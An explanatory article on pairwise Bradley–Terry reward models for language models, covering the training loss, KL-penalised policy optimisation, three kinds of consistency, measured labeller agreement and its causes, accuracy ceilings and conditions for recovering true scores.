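# Pairwise Reward Models Trained on Subjective and Noisy Human Labels: When They Can Be Trusted and Where They Fail

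## What is a pairwise reward model, and what would it mean for it to be consistent?

A pairwise reward model gives each response from an AI system, called the policy, a single number as its score. A response is one candidate output to a given prompt. The model learns to score responses from the choices of labellers, people who say which of two responses is better. Developers of language models use the score in place of human judgement when they train a policy or choose among its outputs, because both tasks need far more judgements than people could supply. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, and whether it is good enough depends a great deal on what it is used for.

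The pairwise reward models discussed here are trained on pairs of responses but can then score a single response on its own. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term differently, for a model that reads two responses together and picks the better one. *PaTaRM* (2025) points out that many AI judges that compare two responses this way cannot score a single response.

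### From choices to scores

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising politely, explaining the delay and proposing a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. A labeller picks the first. The dataset records the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$, but not how much better the winner was.

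The reward model $r(x,y)$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, that layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Something then has to connect numbers to choices, and the standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

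$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a \succ b$ means that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, the gap equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A response that wins 88% of the time must therefore score about $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ above the other.

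Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each choice the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the first response 2 points above the second. The loss is 0.13 if the labeller picked the first response and 2.13 if the labeller picked the second, so the loss is large when the model is confidently wrong. If the model cannot tell which response is better, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of zero, where the loss is 0.69 whichever response the labeller picked. If 100 labellers saw the same pair and 73 chose the first response, the total loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1, where the model predicts that 73% of labellers choose the first response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

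In practice nobody collects 100 verdicts on every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot leaderboards, which fit the same formula to 130 systems using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a reward-modelling dataset, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Its score can't be estimated separately, so the network has to infer it from features the response shares with others. The theory of recovery covers how well this works and under what assumptions.

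Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same 73% as scores of 103 and 102. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell whether a poem that scores 5 is better than an answer to a tax question that scores 4, unless labellers have compared responses across prompts (Sun and colleagues argue that they should). Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling every score, for example, raises the 73% to 88%.

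The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeller has a fixed verdict on any pair, shifted by a personal bias, and that the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a logistic distribution. They note that the randomness could equally well lie in the act of choosing. So a 73% preference may mean that every labeller wavers, or that 73 people in 100 firmly want one thing and 27 firmly want the other. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them, which may be quite bad for the 27.

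### What the score is used for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy, and only the ranking of the N candidates matters.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever the model happens to score highest, including responses unlike anything labellers ever saw. Developers therefore limit how far the policy may move from its starting point $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. A cap on it is a KL budget. Most training recipes charge for the distance instead of capping it:

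$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a tighter budget. This problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out along with its consequences:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, then between those two, the new policy produces the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. The constant that training leaves undetermined again has no effect, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, but the size of the gap between scores does matter. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, rearranges this solution to express scores in terms of the policy's own probabilities,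 so it fits the Bradley–Terry model within the policy and needs no separate reward model.

### From psychophysics to 2026

The mathematics is much older than reward models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare two stimuli through impressions that contain Gaussian noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, and Duncan Luce derived it from a general theory of choice in 1959. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, asking people to compare short clips of behaviour in games and simulated robotics. A team at OpenAI used the method for text summarisation in 2020, and in 2022 InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made it the standard way to train a language model to follow instructions.

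Human feedback is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others. Automatic checking suits mathematics and code because a program can compare an answer with a known solution. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge assesses one by one before the results are combined into a single number. Among laboratories that have published their methods, DeepSeek, in China, has gone furthest with these alternatives. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, which uses a rubric to reason in words about a response. The policy network itself acts as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer jointly.

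That is one laboratory's choice, and others may choose differently. Researchers still use scalar models. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 participants, fitted five small Bradley–Terry models, and trained a policy against their average score. Using a generative judge also doesn't eliminate human labels. DeepSeek still uses some, though it reports needing only a small, varied set.

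### Why people compare instead of rating

Asking for ratings seems more informative than asking for a comparison, because you can always tell from two ratings which response the labeller preferred, while a comparison yields a single bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 participants either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

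| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
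| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*These tasks have no right answer, so "error" is the share of answers on which participants contradicted one another.

Comparing did better than rating every time, though by very different margins. Part of the saving in time may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two, but that explains the difference in errors less easily. People evidently do not compare two things by rating each and then subtracting. Ratings also depend on each labeller's personal scale, so one labeller's 4 can be another's 3, and the same labeller's scale may drift over an afternoon.

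Comparisons can be less noisy than ratings and still give a worse final estimate, because each comparison carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out this trade-off under Thurstone's model. With $d$ items, $n$ ratings and rating noise of variance $\sigma_c^2$, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For $n$ comparisons with noise variance $\sigma_o^2$, it is $d\sigma_o^2/n$, up to a factor that depends on how widely the true scores spread relative to the noise. The later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), explains that because both errors scale the same way with $n$ and $d$, the better format depends on the two noise levels and the range of scores, not on the amount of data. The experiments support this. When the researchers estimated scores from five workers in each format, comparisons halved the squared error on city distances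 (0.168 against 0.330). On spelling, where the two formats were about equally noisy, ratings had a very slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons still gave the better ranking in both tasks.

The closest evidence on language models comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), in which labellers rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference between them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale missed real distinctions. Yet the reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which checks how often a model scores the better of two responses higher, while the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight in the Bradley–Terry loss raised that score to 92.7. Starting that training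 from the ratings model raised it to 93.7, and some further tuning raised it to 94.1. These are small differences on one benchmark, and the labellers had already rated the responses when they compared them, but the ratings model's lead over the plain Bradley–Terry model still counts against the view that comparisons are simply better data.

Comparing responses can also distort judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the loser to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without making it better. Across four open models, the verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Comparison seems to magnify whatever differs between two texts, including style. The experiment used AI judges, so it is only suggestive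 about people. Separate scores, however, tied at least 84% of the time on pairs matched for quality. That is right for those pairs, but a scale that ties so readily will also miss small differences that matter, as NVIDIA's labellers showed.

Much recent work therefore combines ratings with comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) simulated labellers with a fixed amount of effort and found that a mixture helps when the best items matter most and a first round of low-effort ratings decides which items to compare. In one setting, where a comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating, a measure of accuracy weighted towards the top items rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Mixing the formats made little difference when all items counted equally. The simulated labellers followed the model used to analyse their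 answers, which real labellers may not. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps to comparisons but adds information on how strong each preference is. On a newer version of RewardBench, its best method matched plain Bradley–Terry training while using about 30% fewer pairs.

When numerical scores already exist, one can train on them directly or on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that for linear models neither option is always better. Differencing removes any disturbance that shifts all the scores for a prompt together, as when a prompt makes every response look bad, but it can also make the estimates noisier.

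### Three kinds of consistency

Statisticians call a method consistent if it gets the right answer given unlimited data. For a reward model, "the right answer" can mean at least three things.

These three kinds of consistency all describe a model fitted with unlimited data. Probability consistency is the most demanding with respect to the labels, because it requires the model to give the true probability of each choice. Order consistency requires only that the model rank responses correctly, whatever the exact scores. Policy consistency requires that the policy that is best according to the model also be best by the true standard.

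Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and labellers choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A fitted model that scores them 0, 1 and 4 ranks them correctly but gets the probabilities wrong. It predicts that C beats B 95% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. Best-of-N is unaffected, because the model picks the same response as the true scores would, whichever responses are sampled. Sun and colleagues use this point to argue that a reward model need only match the true scores up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves order, and that such a change will not affect the results of optimisation.

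That is correct for selecting among samples, but too generous for training with a KL penalty, which needs the score differences to be right as well as the order. If the starting policy produces A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the true scores of 0, 1 and 2 produces C 67% of the time. Under the fitted scores of 0, 1 and 4, it produces C 94% of the time. This moves the policy much further from its starting point than the gain justifies, so the true value of the objective, score minus penalty, falls from 1.31 to 1.09. A hard cap on the KL divergence tolerates slightly more error than a fixed penalty. If the model had doubled every score, to 0, 2 and 4, the best policy within a given cap would be unchanged, but no choice of cap corrects the uneven stretch from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 4.

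A model can also rank some responses incorrectly and still be policy-consistent for some uses. Suppose it scores responses A, B and C as 1, 0 and 2, which puts A and B in the wrong order. A policy free to choose any response would still choose C, so policy consistency holds for that use. It does not hold for best-of-N, because some draws will contain A and B but not C.

If labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true scores, probability consistency implies the other two kinds, because the right probabilities determine every score difference. Lee and colleagues give a version for imperfect models, in which a small average error in the scores, after subtracting each prompt's mean, limits how much worse the resulting policy can be, provided the data cover the responses that a good policy would choose. Both results depend on the assumption about how labellers choose.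 A reward model could predict every labeller perfectly and still lead to the wrong policy if labellers reliably preferred worse responses, because probability consistency concerns what labellers choose, while policy consistency concerns what is actually good.

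## How often do people disagree about which response is better, and why?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI responses usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The figure depends on who is choosing, which responses they are comparing, and which labels the researchers count.

### Measured agreement

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers compared summaries and counted how often a labeller preferred the same one, excluding pairs on which either person was indifferent. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, to about 80% on the easiest. It reached 95% on pairs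 they had discussed, but *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises reading that figure with caution. People who have discussed a pair are no longer judging it independently. The same caution applies to the 94% agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), whose three labellers decided whether an AI model had agreed with a user inappropriately and discussed conflicting cases before settling on their labels.

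*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the roughly 40 contractors hired for InstructGPT, who had all passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not seem to produce the agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's labellers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic let these labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and did not select them for agreement. The 63% figure comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were harder than average.

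Many newer datasets report kappa instead, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If labellers choose each side equally often, 73% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.73-0.5)/0.5 = 0.46$. Weighted kappa, often used when labellers also rate the strength of their preference, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

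A high published kappa may reflect how much disagreement researchers discarded more than how much people agreed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. For NVIDIA's previous dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for the first round of helpfulness ratings and 0.706 after human reviewers had checked them. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the discarded labels and used the ratings to work out which response each labeller preferred, kappa was 0.389. Removing disagreement may be right for training, but kappa calculated afterwards is a poor guide to how often users would disagree.

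Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Student labellers in *RMB* (2024) agreed 86% of the time on which response was less harmful but only 70% on which was more helpful. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three labellers who judged 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations reached a kappa of 0.52. People in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed just 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Sometimes the way the question is asked causes part of the disagreement. Labellers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.7% of the time when they had to weigh helpfulness and safety together, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when asked about each separately.

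People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by ten points, but it is still low given that the researchers had screened the pairs for large differences.

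If people are this inconsistent in their own judgments, some of the disagreement between two people must come from that inconsistency. One could estimate how much reflects real differences in taste by measuring how often people agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. This study's data don't allow that, since each participant judged responses to their own questions.

### What a split vote can mean

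Suppose ten labellers compare responses A and B, and six pick A. At least five different things could explain the vote.

Some disagreements may be careless mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a labeller who scored the same useless reply, a word-for-word repetition of the prompt, at 1 one time and 47 another on a 100-point scale. The labeller most likely gave the 47 after reading carelessly. More labels reduce the effect of such mistakes, provided the labellers work independently and mostly pay attention. If each labeller picks the wrong response 20% of the time, the majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time with three labellers and about 2% with nine.

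The two responses may also be about equally good. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of labellers judged 209 pairs and were allowed to call a tie. The groups disagreed on 30% of the pairs but picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Collecting more labels won't create a consensus on a near-tie, but it will show that the vote is close to even, which is the right answer.

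Real differences in taste can produce the same level of disagreement. Someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss may want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to express different values. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way on both dimensions studied, religious and traditional against secular, and security against self-expression. More labels would measure this division more precisely but would not remove it. If 60% of people want the secular reply, someone still has to decide how the model should respond to the other 40%.

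The survey also suggests that ordinary datasets understate differences in taste, because labellers can't disagree about responses they never see. When the researchers drew four responses from a language model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing security.

Labellers can share a bias, too. *Methodological reflections* suggests that labellers in the summarisation work may have rewarded summaries for being complete without considering how well they compressed the original, which would favour long ones. A strong bias would lead labellers to agree on the wrong answer, while a weaker one would sway only some of them and split the vote. When labellers share a bias, collecting more labels does harm if anything, because it makes the biased result look more certain.

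Finally, one response may be much better in a way that few labellers notice. Bai and colleagues asked for honest responses, but their labellers often preferred ones containing links that didn't work. Suppose one labeller in five clicks the links and the others choose at random. The response with working links gets 60% of the votes, as if it were only slightly better. Adding more labellers of the same sort wouldn't change that, but labellers with more time, better tools or more expertise would help.

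### Sorting disagreements by cause

Vote counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so someone has to read the responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair divergent if labellers disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one labeller who thought it was significantly better.

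They then drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divergent pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers independently applied it to 50 more pairs from each. These are the eight most common causes. A pair can have several.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered points or headings for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
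| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one, or act like one | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | A method for listing primes, offered for a different problem in algebra | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
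| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and the researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than error. I think the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that most of the disagreement has a plausible explanation other than error. A labeller who picks the 53-word answer may like short answers, or may not have read the long one. Sorting the causes also took judgement, and the three researchers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Errors still played a part in up to a quarter of cases, sometimes because a mistake was hard to spot.

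Differences between people can't explain why one person scores the same response differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, for cases where a labeller had given identical responses to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44. In 25, they judged that the labeller had no real opinion to report. One person, for example, had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14, the labeller seemed to have formed a different view on the spot each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, for instance, can seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. The cases were chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common inconsistency is, and scoring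 a greeting out of 100 is an odder task than choosing between two responses. Still, a labeller who has no opinion but must choose between two responses will choose almost at random.

The same researchers argue that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In a second dataset, of harmfulness scores for prompts, the less consistent half of labellers gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself could explain part of this pattern, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, the less consistent labellers are biased towards leniency, and collecting more labels from the same pool would preserve that bias.

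Other researchers sort pairs automatically. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked how a reward model learned each pair in Anthropic's data. They separated pairs it fitted easily from pairs it kept getting wrong and pairs on which its predictions wavered, many of which people also found hard to tell apart. A policy performed better when its reward model was trained only on the easy pairs than when it was trained on all the pairs. But the harder pairs aren't necessarily noise. A mistaken label and a minority taste can look the same to this test, because both are hard to fit for a model that has learned what most people want. OpenAI's summarisation team also found that filtering generally made its reward models less accurate, and that even low-confidence labels were worth keeping. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues,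 2023) surveyed 95 papers and reported that it was still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective preferences and values. This still seems true in 2026.

### How accurate could a reward model be?

Disagreement limits how well any model can predict a single label, though this limit is usually higher than the rate at which two labellers agree. If a randomly chosen labeller picks the more popular response in a pair with probability $p$, the best possible model always predicts that response and is right with probability $p$. Two independent labellers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is lower than $p$ unless the vote is unanimous or exactly even.

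The average agreement rate between labellers does not determine how accurate the best model can be. Suppose the rate is 73%. Labellers could all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, since $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$. The best model then matches a labeller's choice 73% of the time. Labellers could instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, which also gives agreement of about $0.84^2+0.16^2 = 0.73$, but the best model then matches a labeller's choice 84% of the time.

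These two cases are the extremes. Write $m = 2p-1$ for the margin of the vote, which lies between 0 and 1. Agreement on a pair is $(1+m^2)/2$ and the best accuracy is $(1+m)/2$. The average of $m$ is at least the average of $m^2$ and at most its square root, so average agreement $A$ puts the ceiling $C$ in the range

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

When two labellers agree 56% of the time, as they do on persuasiveness, the highest possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice is between 56% and 67%. When they agree 86% of the time, it is between 86% and 92%. These ranges assume that labellers choose independently, come from the same pool as the people whose choices are being predicted, and cannot choose a tie.

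InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of unseen labellers with 69.6%. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so 72.4% could be almost the best accuracy possible or about 11 points below it, depending on how the disagreement was spread across comparisons.

In the summarisation data, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on pairs that enough labellers had judged. A majority would have done no better than a single label if disagreement came only from coin-toss pairs, and would have reached 78% if every pair were equally uncertain. This suggests that those pairs were much closer to equally uncertain, which puts the ceiling at roughly 80% or slightly more, assuming that researchers choose the way labellers do.

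A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another without knowing anything they don't, because it has learned from many labellers, whose individual slips and quirks partly cancel. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority's choice of the more persuasive argument 72% of the time, although two people agreed only 56% of the time. But a majority's choice is easier to match than one person's. On average 65% of people sided with the majority, so even a model that always named the majority's choice would have matched individuals only about 65% of the time. Ratings show a similar pattern. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against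 0.32 on a chance-corrected scale). When the researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the people differed, they tended to side with o3, so averaging may not fully explain that result.

### Do larger models do better on subjective tests?

If disagreement caps accuracy, larger models and more data should help less where people disagree more. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using votes as labels. On tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or answers that miss the point, all the models improved steadily with more data. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the largest model kept improving with more data, while the smallest did not improve. On subjective tests, with labels from chatbot users, trained labellers or GPT-4,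 more data soon stopped helping and sometimes increased the loss. The 7-billion and 72-billion models did about equally well on these tests.

A ceiling would explain why performance levels off, but not why it gets worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were learning something that conflicted with the tests. With more training, the models relied less on length and formatting, which chatbot users and GPT-4 continued to reward. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human labels, so size had been helping. More training data still didn't help, and the researchers don't explain why.

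Larger models were also only slightly better at predicting chatbot users' choices after further training on HelpSteer2. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy on these choices from 64.9% to 66.7%, compared with a rise from 66.5% to 75.0% on knowledge questions. Accuracy on users' choices may be close to the highest achievable, but nobody can tell without several votes on the same pairs.

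A reward model can score poorly on a subjective test even when people's preferences are predictable. ByteDance's *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, screened out factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three expert labellers favoured the same text. Four ordinary scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than chance, but a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in words before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Reasoning alone doesn't explain its higher score, because two similar reasoning models scored only 57% and 63%.

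The scalar result deserves some caution. One of the four scalar models was built for mathematics, and its published English scores are identical to those of the 27-billion-parameter model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper's claim that the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than smaller ones depends partly on those scores. The other two scalar models scored 53% and 63% in English, still far below 81.8%.

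## When does fitting the model to noisy choices recover the true scores?

The most favourable case for a reward model is one where every response has one true score and labellers choose between responses with exactly the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. All their disagreement then comes from chance, and this noise helps the model recover the true scores.

Three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 0, 1 and 3. If labellers never made mistakes, B would always beat A and C would always beat B. The same would happen with scores of 0, 99 and 100, so error-free choices would reveal only the order of the scores. If choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 88% of the time with the original scores. The log-odds of these probabilities are 1 and 2, which are the gaps between the scores.

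There is some evidence that the score gaps a model learns this way reflect how strongly people prefer one option to the other. *ResponseRank* reports that gaps learned from binary choices alone often correlate with how long people took to choose, as one would expect if people decide faster when one option is much better.

### The classical conditions

Training with the Bradley–Terry loss is what statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. For a fixed set of responses, it recovers the true scores as comparisons accumulate. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, give a short proof. As the number of labellers grows, the share of wins on each pair approaches its true probability $p$. If the model predicts $q$, the average log-likelihood on that pair approaches

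$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is largest at $q=p$. The true scores give $q=p$ on every pair at once, so no other scores can do better. If only one set of scores achieves the maximum, it must be the true one. The proof assumes that comparisons are independent and that every labeller faces the various pairs with the same expected frequencies.

The scores are determined only up to an added constant, so statisticians either set one response's score to zero or make all the scores sum to zero. Both rules give the same gaps between scores, but Wu and colleagues show that the zero-sum rule gives the smallest total variance. If the response set to zero has been in few comparisons, every other score becomes more uncertain.

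A finite fit also needs a connected win graph, which has an arrow from one response to another whenever the first has beaten the second at least once. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite and unique fit exists, up to the constant, exactly when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. This means that however the responses are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If the groups were never compared, any shift between their scores fits equally well. If one group won every comparison, the fitted gap between them is infinite.

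An unbeaten response is the simplest example. Suppose A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons. The total loss is 1.27 at a score gap of 2, 0.07 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The same result follows from an equation that Ernst Zermelo used in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry published the model. Rearranged slightly, the equation shows that at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model would therefore have to predict that an unbeaten response wins every time, and no finite score does that. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) studies algorithms based on Zermelo's equation.

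Such records are common even when the true gap is modest. If A's true score is 2 points above B's, A wins all ten comparisons 28% of the time. At a gap of 5, this happens 94% of the time. A finite fit is more likely with more comparisons and a narrower range of scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) extends earlier conditions of this kind to any pattern of comparisons. One can also alter the record slightly, for example by crediting each loser with a small fraction of a win. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proves that this altered fit still converges as the number of competitors grows, if their strengths don't vary too widely and every pair shares enough opponents.

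Language-model data violate Ford's condition about as badly as possible. If each response appears in a single comparison, every response is either unbeaten or winless, and the win graph consists of disconnected edges. Sun and colleagues report that estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, and that the best known method needs about $N\log^3 N$. A typical reward-modelling dataset has only $N/2$. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, while the lower bound is on the order of a million.

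### One comparison per response

The classical assumption that fits language-model data worst is that each response has its own record of comparisons. A reward model instead assumes that responses with similar features should have similar scores.

The simplest version makes the score a weighted sum of $d$ features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Each comparison then provides information about the weights, and a response that no labeller has seen still gets a score from its features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the features from a language model with its last layer removed. With $n$ comparisons whose feature differences cover every direction, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

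$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\,n}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps over the training pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, so it no longer matters that each response is compared only once. The constant $\gamma$ shrinks as the range of scores widens.

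To recover the true scores, Zhu and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true score is exactly linear in the features, that training doesn't change the features, and that scores stay within a known limit. Training usually does change the features in real reward models, because developers adjust the whole network.

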